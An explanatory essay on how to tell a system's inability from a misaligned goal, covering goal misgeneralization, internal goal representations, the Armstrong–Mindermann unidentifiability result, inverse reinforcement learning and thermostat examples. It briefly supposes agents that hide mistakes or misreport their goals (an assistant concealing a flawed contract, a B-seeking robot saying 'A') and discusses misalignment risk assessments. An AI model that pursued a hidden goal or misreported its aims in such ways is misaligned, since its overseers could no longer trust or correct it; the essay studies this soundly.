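# Telling inability from a misaligned goal, and whether it takes an internal representation of goals

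## Two explanations of the same failure

When a system does not do what someone wanted, it may have been unable to, or it may have been pursuing a different goal. People readily make this distinction about employees, children and dogs. It has become a technical matter in artificial intelligence because the two explanations call for different fixes. It also raises an older question from philosophy and psychology about what must be true of something for it to have a goal.

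Suppose a manager on the way to meet a client asks an assistant for the client's current contract, and the assistant brings last year's. The assistant may not have known that someone had moved the files in January, or may not have had a key to the new cabinet. Or the assistant may have made a mistake when drafting the current contract and not want the manager to read it yet. The manager sees the same wrong contract either way.

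An *intended goal* is what a designer or user wants a system to achieve. Here, the manager wants the current contract in hand before the meeting. A *capability limitation* is a lack of knowledge, skill or means that keeps a system from doing something whatever its goal. The missing key is one, since an assistant trying to steal the contract couldn't have opened the locked cabinet either. A *misaligned goal* is a goal of the system's own that conflicts with the intended goal, such as keeping the mistake out of sight.

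The assistant's picture of the office, including what each cabinet holds and what would follow from opening it, is a *world model*. A *planner* turns a goal and a world model into a choice of action. An assistant with the right goal and an accurate picture of the office can still plan badly and walk to the wrong floor. A *policy* is the rule, learned or built in, by which a system picks an action in each situation. The assistant's policy might be to take the front folder from the second cabinet whenever anyone asks for a contract. Such a rule can come from planning, or from habit in an assistant who stopped thinking years ago about what people do with the folders. Whether an assistant acting from habit is pursuing any goal is open to dispute, and the same dispute arises over machines.

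### Could not, or did not

In *What is the alignment problem?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that a working AI system must be capable, meaning that it could do the intended task, and aligned, meaning that it does the task as well as it could. A system that meets both conditions does the task, so one that doesn't has a capability problem, an alignment problem, or both. For example, an assistant who has no key, and who would not have looked very hard with one, has both problems.

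The division covers every case, but to call a system misaligned, one has to show that it could have done what it did not do. Leike grants that this is very hard to prove in general. He gives the example of a customer service representative who does not answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden staff to give it, and a caller has little chance of telling which without looking inside the company.

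In that example, the employer who forbids the answer gets what they want. A reader replying to Leike's essay made the same point about his other cases, which include unwanted promotional email and the advertisement before a music video. These systems serve someone other than the person complaining. Designers and users often want different things, so whether a system is misaligned depends on whose intention counts.

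Another of Leike's cases is a computer that restarts without saving a file. He writes that the people and systems on his list were clearly capable and "just decided not to", and a second reader asked what it means for a system to decide. The objection is fair. The computer could have saved the file, so it has an alignment problem by Leike's definition, but it is far from obvious that anything in it favoured restarting over saving. His definition covers any gap between what a system could do and what it does, and a misaligned goal is only one possible cause of that gap.

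### Why the repair depends on the explanation

A manager who confuses the two explanations will at least waste some effort, because a floor plan of the filing room won't help if the assistant is hiding something. With a system that plans, the same mistake can make the problem worse.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a policy that behaved well in training and then fails in new surroundings. It may simply act incompetently there. Or it may keep its skills and use them for a goal other than the intended one, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. To show why the difference matters, they describe an agent that plans with two learned models:

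- The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each state of the world at time t, given the previous state and the action that the agent took in it.
- The reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), gives the reward to expect in a state. It is the agent's learned estimate of a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or action.

The agent uses the transition model to forecast where a course of action would lead and the reward model to score the forecast. A better transition model improves the forecasts and so probably reduces incompetence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better forecasts can increase the harm, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

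Suppose an office robot has learned to fetch folders. In training, the wanted folder was always thick, so the robot's reward model assigns 1 to holding a thick folder and 0 to holding a thin one. Today the manager wants the thin folder in the blue cabinet, and the green cabinet holds a thick one. If the robot's transition model cannot predict which cabinet yields which folder, the robot picks a cabinet at random and fetches the wanted folder half the time. If the robot then learns what is in each cabinet, it goes to the green one every time and never fetches the wanted folder. Had its reward model favoured whichever folder the manager asked for, learning what was in each cabinet would have raised its success rate from 50% to 100%.

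Ngo and colleagues argue that a system should not be expected to adopt its developers' intended goal just because it is capable enough to work out what that goal is. A training algorithm, rather than the system itself, selects the system's goals. It selects them for scoring well in training and for other properties, such as simplicity, that have no particular connection with being desirable. Knowledge of the intended goal is part of the system's world model, and a system with a different goal can use that knowledge like any other fact. For example, the assistant who is hiding a mistake still knows which contract the manager wants.

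The argument is clearest for an agent built in two parts, where an engineer can improve one without changing the other. Ngo and colleagues draw intuitions from such agents about a wider class of systems, many of which aren't divided this way.

Inability can also produce good behaviour. An assistant who means to bring the manager last year's contract instead of the current one may mix up the cabinets and bring the right one by mistake. This possibility matters in judging commercial AI models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and, separately, that severe misalignment is unlikely. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the case using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes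 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Developers are working hard to remove the limits on capabilities, and this reason for reassurance will no longer hold once those limits are gone.

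### Goals as parts of a system

In an agent with a separate reward model, "goal" refers to something fairly definite. For systems without one, Ngo and colleagues define goals more broadly. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting what will bring about certain favoured outcomes, and those outcomes are its goals. An *internal goal representation* is then a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and helps cause the system to choose behaviour that leads to it.

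Their illustration is PlaNet, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018. PlaNet has a learned transition model, a learned reward model and a third learned model that estimates the present state of its surroundings. At every timestep it goes through the following routine:

1. It estimates the present state from all its observations and actions so far.
2. It sets up a probability distribution over sequences of actions, reaching a fixed number of steps into the future.
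3. It draws many sequences from this distribution. For each one, the transition model predicts the series of states that could result, and the reward model estimates the total reward along the way.
4. It uses the scores to refine the distribution, so that high-scoring sequences become more likely, and it draws and scores again.
5. It acts on the result, and at the next timestep it starts over.

In the terms from the filing room, the state estimate and the transition model make up the world model, the procedure that draws and scores sequences is the planner, and the reward model is where one would look for a goal.

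Ngo and colleagues count the contents of a reward model as goals only if the model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes in the environment, and they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. A reward model might give accurate outputs in training by responding to some incidental pattern in the camera image. It would then rank plans without representing any outcome that a person would recognise. They consider AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, a better-supported example because researchers who examined its network found that it had learned a range of human chess concepts, including "king safety".

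The definition is deliberately loose in places. A stricter one would require the system to make its decisions with an internal function that assigns values to high-level outcomes. Ngo and colleagues don't require this because it is hard to specify what would qualify. Their definition also allows a system to have several goals at once, some aligned and some misaligned, which may conflict in a new situation. It does not explicitly distinguish goals a system pursues for their own sake from goals it pursues as a means. They note that a strict reading of "consistently" would make this distinction, because a system that drops an outcome as soon as it stops being useful for something else was not pursuing it consistently.

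Most disagreement concerns single neural networks trained to act, with no separate model of the world or of reward. Such a network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activity. In 2022 Ngo and colleagues wrote that the extent to which existing networks do this is an important open question, and they pointed to evidence that such representations can arise without anyone building them in. In a 2019 experiment, Freeman and colleagues trained models to drive in a simple car-racing game, and the models learned to predict the outcomes of actions without being trained to do so.

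### Does the distinction need representations?

A stronger thesis is that without an internal representation of goals, there is no distinction between inability and a misaligned goal. On this view, saying that a system pursued the wrong thing is a claim about a cause inside it. If no state in the system represents an outcome and steers its behaviour, that cause doesn't exist. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines goals in a way that has this consequence. It identifies a policy's goals with internal representations of features of outcomes, stored in the network's weights, that correlate strongly with the policy's own estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A policy that has learned no goals in this sense is "neither aligned nor misaligned".

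One reason to accept the thesis is that people who ask why a system misbehaved usually want to know the cause, so that they know what to expect next time and what to change. There is also some evidence that networks contain the right sort of state. The essay cites an agent that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III. Researchers found individual neurons in the agent that respond when the opposing side takes its flag or when a teammate is holding one. But nobody knew exactly how those neurons influenced what the agent did, and a neuron that registers a stolen flag may be part of the world model alone. A representation counts as a goal only if it affects which outcomes the agent steers towards.

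The main opposing view is that a system's goal is only what its behaviour is consistent with. This view is related to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Rohin Shah and colleagues have also defined goal misgeneralization without mentioning representations. *Outer vs inner misalignment* sets out a behavioural scheme that classifies a trained policy's failures by how it acts in a new environment. If it behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to carry over. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the fault lies with alignment, and one can classify it further by checking whether the behaviour would have earned high reward under the original reward function. None of this requires examining the system's internals, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can interpret them reliably.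 *Outer vs inner misalignment* rates the behavioural definitions as more precise, but favours the representational definition for thinking about future systems that are more goal-directed.

The weak point of the behavioural scheme is the word "competently". As one commenter on the essay pointed out, every policy is optimal for some reward function. If a reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to all others, no policy can do better. By that measure, an assistant who goes to the wrong cabinet by mistake is perfectly competent at fetching the wrong folder, and no behaviour counts as incompetent. The commenter suggests counting only reward functions that seem reasonable, or looking for behaviour that would serve a wide range of goals, such as staying alive in a game. Both remedies require deciding in advance which goals are worth considering.

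The two views disagree about the assistant who works from habit. Suppose the walk to the second cabinet has become automatic, the assistant has no mental representation of the contract or its use on the way there, and the second cabinet has held last year's contracts since January. Someone who accepts the thesis will find no misaligned goal, only a habit that suited the office before it changed. Someone who rejects it will want to see more behaviour first. If the assistant also takes detours around a blocked corridor, and follows last year's contracts when somebody moves them to another room, this person will conclude that fetching last year's contracts is the assistant's goal, with or without a mental representation of it.

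## A robot at the wrong door: why behaviour alone does not settle the question

A delivery robot stands in a corridor between two doors. Parcel A is behind the door on the left, and parcel B is behind the door on the right. The robot's owner sends it for A, but it opens the door on the right and comes back with B.

Suppose the owner's reward function, R, gives 1 if the robot returns with A, −1 if it returns with B and 0 if it returns with nothing. The robot keeps a record of what lies behind each door, and it can open the left door, open the right door or wait in the corridor. At least five different robots would have opened the right door:

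- A misinformed robot wants A and picks the option with the highest score under R, but its record wrongly puts A on the right.
- A muddled robot wants A and has a correct record, but it turns right whenever its plan says left, and left whenever its plan says right.
- A self-defeating robot wants A and has a correct record, but its planner picks the option with the lowest score.
- A B-seeking robot has a correct record and a good planner, but its reward function is −R, which gives 1 for B and −1 for A.
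- A right-turning robot opens whatever door is on the right and wants nothing.

The misinformed, muddled and self-defeating robots have the intended goal and a capability limitation. The B-seeking robot has a misaligned goal.

Swapping the parcels and sending the robot out again does not distinguish the five robots if nobody tells them about the swap. All five act on the records or rules they already have, so they open the same door as before. This time they come back with A, which the owner could easily mistake for a cure. The swap becomes informative if the robot also gets an accurate map, which replaces its record and marks any blocked door.

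| Robot | First run | Accurate map | Parcels swapped, accurate map | Right door blocked, accurate map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | right | left | right | left |
| Muddled | right | right | left | pushes at the right door |
| Self-defeating | right | right | left | waits |
| B-seeking | right | right | left | waits |
| Right-turning | right | right | right | pushes at the right door |

Once a map shows the misinformed robot where A is, it goes left. The right-turning robot ignores where the parcels are, so it still goes right when they are swapped. When the right door is blocked, the muddled robot plans to go left, which makes it turn right and hit the obstacle. The misinformed, muddled and right-turning robots therefore each have a distinct row of results, but the self-defeating and B-seeking robots have identical rows.

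### The pair that no experiment separates

Adding more columns would never make their rows differ. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the order of the options, so the lowest option under R is always the highest under −R. This is also true when outcomes are uncertain. If the corridor had a third door, with a 0.3 chance of A behind it and a 0.7 chance of B, its expected score would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under R, and 0.4 under −R. With the right door blocked, the self-defeating robot would pick the lowest of 1 (the left door), 0 (waiting) and −0.4 (the third door), and the B-seeking robot would pick the highest of −1, 0 and 0.4, so both would open the third door.

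Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching them. Most such methods assume that people act optimally, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a method has to infer how they choose their actions (the planner) as well as what they want (the reward function).

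In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, written p(R) = π. The planner includes everything that comes between the reward function and the act, such as biases and false beliefs. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add no information.

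Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is a single step: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The robot's behaviour at the doors is therefore compatible with wanting A, wanting B or wanting the corridor to flood. Armstrong and Mindermann also give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy whatever:

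- A planner that ignores its input and returns π, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The anti-greedy pair illustrates a general rule. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward function in any explanation of a policy gives another explanation of the same policy. The self-defeating and B-seeking robots are related in this way.

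The pair with zero reward is a problem for the right-turning robot's row in the table. The swap excludes a robot that always turns right, but not one with separate rules for a map with B on the right, a map with B on the left and a blocked door. Such a robot would have no goal, yet it would behave exactly as the B-seeking robot does in every column.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

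When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. A very short program gets from any planner and reward function to the policy, because it only has to apply one to the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
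2. A very short program also gets from the policy to each of the degenerate pairs. So these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A pair that a sensible person would accept has to contain a good deal more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account of what a shopper wants has to decide how much of each price was taste and how much was bias, and the shopper's behaviour doesn't come with that information attached.

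A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour a degenerate pair over the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann found that measures that count a program's running time as well as its length did not solve the problem either.

They argue for the third step informally and call it a conjecture. One critic replied that the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if people's brains generate their behaviour from something like a planner and a reward function. The critic also compared the problem with physics, where one can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. That split also has degenerate solutions, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that will ever happen, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics.

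The criticism weakens the third step much more than it weakens the argument from reversed twins. "Pick the highest score, where B scores 1 and A scores −1" is as long as "pick the lowest score, where A scores 1 and B scores −1". One could be shorter in some programming language, but only because the language's designers chose a shorter word for "highest" than for "lowest". A physicist could also add two cancelling minus signs to a theory and lose nothing, because the predictions would be the same. But the robot's owner wants to know whether the fault is in the planner or in the goal, and the two minus signs change the answer.

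Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

### What experiments can identify once someone grants the assumptions

The strongest normative assumption is that the agent always acts optimally for its reward function. This rules out the self-defeating robot and makes experiments much more powerful. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. Its behaviour in the original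 grid fits both accounts, but an experimenter can move the walls. In one rearrangement, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

If experimenters can change the environment in any way they like, Amin and Singh show that they need very few experiments. For d states, the number required to estimate every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). The method has two stages:

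1. The experimenter sets the states against each other in pairs, offering the agent a choice between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar contest finds the worst.
2. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, and adjusts the odds. Suppose A is the best parcel and B the worst. If a robot with parcel C would exchange it for a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B, but not for a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, then C is worth between 0.70 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 for B to 1 for A.

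Experimenters with less freedom do worse. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the best square had a reward of 10, Amin and Singh tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze. Even the most accurate was off by more than 5, on average, for at least one square.

No experiment can fully determine an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting in dollars or cents. Multiplying by −1 instead turns a reward function R into −R, which reverses the agent's preferences. An observer can rule out −R only by assuming that the agent is trying to get the highest reward. No experiment can rule out a constant reward function either, because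 every policy is optimal for an agent that values everything equally. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to give the right answer only for agents whose reward function is not constant.

Their experimenter can watch the agent in any environment of interest, but in practice people often want to know what a system will do somewhere it has never been. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an optimal agent whose goal the observer knows and whose world model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it trained. Even then, its behaviour in a new environment may be unpredictable.

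Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and blood pressure has two levels. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types had before. The training data contain nothing about how the other three types respond at that level. Two world models can therefore agree on all the training data and disagree about the new patients:

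| Share of new patients whom the treatment helps | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| According to one world model | 20% | 80% |
| According to the other | 80% | 40% |

Suppose treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients, but the AI has learned the other model. It will switch to treatment 0 and help only 20% of them. Like the misinformed robot, the AI had the intended goal throughout but was wrong about something it could not have learned from its training data. A doctor who saw the switch might still suspect that the AI had never cared about health.

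Behaviour does give some information about the AI's choice. Before anyone looks at the data, the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anything from −1 to 1. The training data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, which is still too wide to rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues then consider an AI that may be pursuing a proxy for health instead of health itself. If the proxy registers health in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the range returns to −1 to 1, and the training data give no information about which treatment the AI will prefer for the new patients. The owner of a misbehaving robot may be in this position, since the owner is still trying to find out the robot's goal.

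*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) used neural networks to examine over 1.5 million sequences of behaviour from language-model agents with 36 behavioural profiles. The networks identified the agents' motivations with 98–100% accuracy, but reached at most 34% for their belief systems, which determine how the agents interpret their objectives. The accuracy for motivations is consistent with the theorem, because the fixed set of profiles serves as a normative assumption. It excludes in advance every combination of goal and planner that isn't on the list.

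### More than behaviour to go on

People routinely tell incompetence from ill will, and often agree about which it is. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) used the same distinction to propose two scales for how well an AI system copes with new situations, one for its capabilities and one for its alignment, but acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure either.

One commenter suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a new system on that reward function, and counting the training steps the new system needs to match the original's performance. But inferring the reward function already requires a way to tell the system's goal from its mistakes.

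In another discussion of the two scales, a participant asked what use they were if nobody could split a policy into a planner and a goal. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann had only ruled out doing this from behaviour alone, without further assumptions, and that people have further information all the time. With an AI model, for example, they can try extra training or a different prompt. The person replying also mentioned robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In unfamiliar surroundings, these robots often score badly on the reward function their engineers wrote, because the search fails to find a good plan. One could calculate a different reward function that makes the robot's clumsy movements optimal, but the engineers know the robot isn't using it.

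This is a good reply, but its examples are of two kinds. The engineers know something about how the robot works. Extra training and new prompts produce more behaviour, much as the map does for the delivery robot, and that behaviour is informative only if we have already set aside perverse planners.

People dismiss these explanations for reasons they rarely state. Suppose the delivery robot also steers around walls and recharges before its battery runs out. If it is self-defeating, it always gets the lowest score it can, so its reward function must give high scores to collisions and flat batteries. Anyone who says the robot wants A must then also say that it wants to crash and run out of power, and that it always fails at all three. Almost everyone would reject this, because they assume that agents get at least some of what they want and that most agents would rather not crash. These assumptions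 are reasonable, but the robot's behaviour doesn't establish them.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denies that the theorem leads to radical scepticism. He suggests that people read each other easily because they share a built-in way of interpreting behaviour, which works partly by projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto others. An algorithm might pick this up from a few labelled examples of preferences and biases, and then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. But if preferences and biases are closely entangled in the brain, a few examples won't be enough. The algorithm would then treat a psychology paper as just another human action, without learning from it what a preference is. Asking the robot what it wanted runs into the same problem, because its answer is also behaviour, and a robot seeking B might have reasons to say "A".

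### Three readings of the thesis

According to one thesis, there is no distinction between inability and a misaligned goal without an internal representation of goals. This can be a claim about facts, about knowledge or about prediction, and the example of the robot at the door has different implications for each.

As a claim about facts, it means that if nothing inside the robot represents getting a particular parcel, there is no fact about whether the robot wanted A and failed or wanted B and succeeded. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives this reading some support. If complete knowledge of the robot's behaviour fits both explanations, then whatever makes one of them true must be something besides behaviour, and the robot's internal workings are an obvious candidate. But someone who favours Dennett's intentional stance can reply that a system has whatever goal the best interpretation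 of its behaviour assigns to it, and that a good interpretation makes the system as rational as the evidence allows. On that view, a robot that behaves like the B-seeking one wants B, whatever is inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious. Many attributions of beliefs may lead to the same predictions, and there may be no ground truth about which one a system has. That would limit how precisely anyone can specify a belief, without making talk of beliefs meaningless.

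As a claim about knowledge, the thesis is too strong. It allows that the robot may have a goal, but says that nobody can find out what the goal is without evidence about the robot's representations. Given ordinary assumptions about planners, an engineer can use the map to identify the misinformed robot without opening it up. Knowing how the robot was built can also help. If the same planner has worked well in a thousand other robots, the engineer has good reason to suspect this robot's goal or its record before its planner.

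The difficulty is greater when neither goals nor beliefs are known. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its movements where it believes the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that with AI systems, researchers are often uncertain about both. For example, a robot that wanted A and planned well, but consistently misread "A" as "B" and "B" as "A", would match the B-seeking robot in every column of the table.

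As a claim about prediction, the thesis is that the distinction has no practical use without representations. That is false for most of the explanations in the table. A map will help a robot that was misinformed but not one that is after B, and the owner can act on either explanation without knowing how the robot stores anything. The claim is correct for the self-defeating and B-seeking robots as long as nobody modifies them, but they respond differently to repairs. If an engineer installs a planner that picks the highest score, the self-defeating robot starts to fetch A and the B-seeking robot continues to fetch B. If the engineer installs R as the reward function instead, only the B-seeking robot starts to fetch A. Both repairs require a robot with a planner and a reward function that an engineer can replace separately.

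### Opening the robot

Looking inside an agent can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money, or she may love him and want to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two goals are exact negatives of each other for this hand.

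Alice could have used either of two algorithms to decide. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know whether she was after money or love, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning stands for that. Armstrong and Mindermann note that whether it does is an instance of the old problem of how symbols get their meaning.

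The delivery robot presents the same problem. Suppose an engineer finds that, for each parcel, the robot stores 1 for door A and −1 for door B, and that a routine picks the door with the lower number. The numbers could be rewards, in which case the robot's goal is door A and its planner wrongly picks the door with the lower reward. They could also be costs, in which case its goal is door B and its planner works correctly. Picking the lower number isn't itself evidence of a fault, since a route planner that minimises distance does the same. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a neural network's internal activity, might find the numbers without showing whether high values are good or bad.

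The engineer also has to check where the number comes from and what else the robot uses it for. If the number goes up whenever a parcel matches the order, and the robot reports high values to its owner as successful deliveries, it is probably a reward and the routine has a sign error. Philosophers disagree about what gives an inner state its content, but its history and its use are both serious candidates.

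*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates the form of a goal representation from its content, as linguists separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning. A reward of 7, for example, gets its content only from the preferences between policies that result when some rule combines rewards over time and across possible outcomes. Two representations can have the same content in different forms. Someone who resolves to eat out less and someone who resolves to cook at home more have similar goals, although cooking dinner is easier to plan than not visiting restaurants.

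Applied to the robot, this suggests that "A scores 1, pick the lowest" and "B scores 1, pick the highest" are two ways of writing down a preference for B. The self-defeating robot would then be a B-seeking robot, and there would be no puzzle about how to tell them apart. But this works only if the routine that picks the lowest number is part of what gives the number its meaning. An engineer who has found a sign error will want to call the routine a fault and say that the robot had the right goal all along. Abel and Ho connect goals to behaviour through a principle of rationality, but the engineer and the owner were trying to decide whether this routine expresses the robot's goal or is a defect in pursuing it.

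A goal need not take the form of a score for each act, which affects what an engineer should expect to find inside a robot. Suppose a robot has to pass through two rooms, each with a left and a right exit, and its owner wants it to use the same side in both rooms but doesn't mind which. Giving each exit in each room a reward and adding the rewards together cannot express this goal. For left-left to beat right-left, the first room's left exit must score higher than its right exit, but for right-right to beat left-right, it must score lower. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem that they proved with other colleagues in 2021. Under this theorem, some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot come from any reward function that depends only on the current situation. A robot could pursue its owner's goal perfectly in both rooms, and an engineer who searched its memory for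 the score of each exit would not find one.

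## The thermostat: does a set point count as a goal?

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, called the *set point*, by turning a heater on and off. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a dial holds the set point, a third part compares the two, and a switch starts or stops the heater. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a simple model that turns the heat on when the room is one degree below the set point and off when it is one degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. Although every part of this mechanism is understood, philosophers and engineers have disagreed for decades about whether it has a goal.

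### Four cold rooms

Suppose the owner of a house wants every room at 20°C. One evening four rooms, each with its own thermostat, are at 16°C. In the bedroom, the heater runs all day but is too weak to warm the room further. In the study, the sensor reads four degrees too high. In the kitchen, a guest has turned the dial down to 16. In the hall, a builder has cut the wire.

| Room | Sensor reading | Set point | Switch | Heater | Kind of failure |
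|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom (weak heater) | 16 | 20 | on | on | inability |
| Study (sensor reads high) | 20 | 20 | off | off | false belief |
| Kitchen (dial set low) | 16 | 16 | off | off | wrong goal |
| Hall (cut wire) | 16 | 20 | on | off | failed execution |

The thermostats in the bedroom, study and hall have the set point the owner wants but lack the means or the information to reach it, so their failures are capability limitations. If a thermostat can have a goal at all, only the one in the kitchen has a misaligned goal.

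Turning every dial up by four degrees does nothing for the bedroom or the hall, but it brings both the study and the kitchen to 20°C. Let T be the temperature of the room, s the set point and e the error of the sensor, so that the reading is T + e. The heat comes on when T + e falls to s − 1, which happens when T is (s − e) − 1, and it goes off when T is (s − e) + 1. The set point and the sensor error therefore affect the room only through the difference s − e. At the original settings, this is 20 − 4 = 16 in the study and 16 − 0 = 16 in the kitchen, so both rooms drift between 15 and 17 degrees, whatever the weather.

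Someone who watched only the heaters could not tell a false belief from a wrong goal in these two rooms. The owner can tell by reading the dials or by holding a good thermometer next to each sensor. The difference matters for later repairs. If the owner corrects the study's temperature by turning its dial to 24°C, and an electrician then replaces the sensor, the room will heat to 24°C.

### Why the set point has to be a separate part

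The four diagnoses depend on changing one thing at a time. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, uses the same idea to define deliberate action. He counts a machine's output as deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To make this precise, he describes the relevant part of the world as a list of quantities, each of which can change while the others stay fixed. For example, suppose u = f(x, y, z), and x, y and z are all 1. If f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, then u is 3 but would have been 5 if x had been 2.

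For a thermostat, the list contains the set point, the sensor's error, the heater's power and the state of the wire. Changing only the set point to 20 warms the kitchen but has no effect in the other three rooms, where it is already 20. McCarthy points out that the world rarely divides into such separate parts, and that the division usually exists only in an approximate model of it. A thermostat comes unusually close to dividing this way because its makers built it so that someone can change the set point without changing anything else.

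Some heaters have a fixed cut-out instead of a dial. The cut-out contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it warms. At a certain temperature it pulls away from a contact and breaks the circuit. Suppose the makers intended this to happen at 20°C, but it happens at 16°C. There is no fact about whether the strip registers 16°C as 20°C or has its set point at 16°C, because the strip is sensor, set point and switch at once. An engineer can change the cut-out temperature by bending or replacing the strip, but there is nothing else to adjust. In the algebra, s − e is 16, but s and e do not exist separately.

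Some of the diagnoses still apply when the thermostat has no dial. If the heater is too weak, the strip stays against its contact and the heater runs all day, just as in the bedroom. A cut wire can also still be diagnosed. But without the dial, there is no distinction between a false belief and a wrong goal.

A marble in a bowl doesn't even have a set point. It rolls to the lowest point from wherever someone releases it, which can look like the pursuit of a goal. If a crumb stops it halfway, one can say that the crumb kept it from reaching the bottom. But if the owner wanted the marble to go somewhere else, the only remedy is to reshape the bowl, and the bowl's shape is also what moves the marble. No one can change the destination without also changing the means of getting there.

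### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), made an early case that machines can be purposeful. It helped to found cybernetics, a field that studied control and communication in machines and living things together. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which used an aircraft's track to forecast its position when a shell arrived.

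Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by the relation between an object's inputs and outputs, deliberately leaving out its inner structure. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock's movement is orderly but isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but it works just as well for random shooting. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is intrinsically purposeful. It depends on *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour so as to reduce that distance. They don't mention thermostats, but the description fits one well, since the gap between the reading and the set point controls the heater.

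The account works particularly well for one kind of inability, in which the goal is right but the control is poor. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light but turns too far. It then receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

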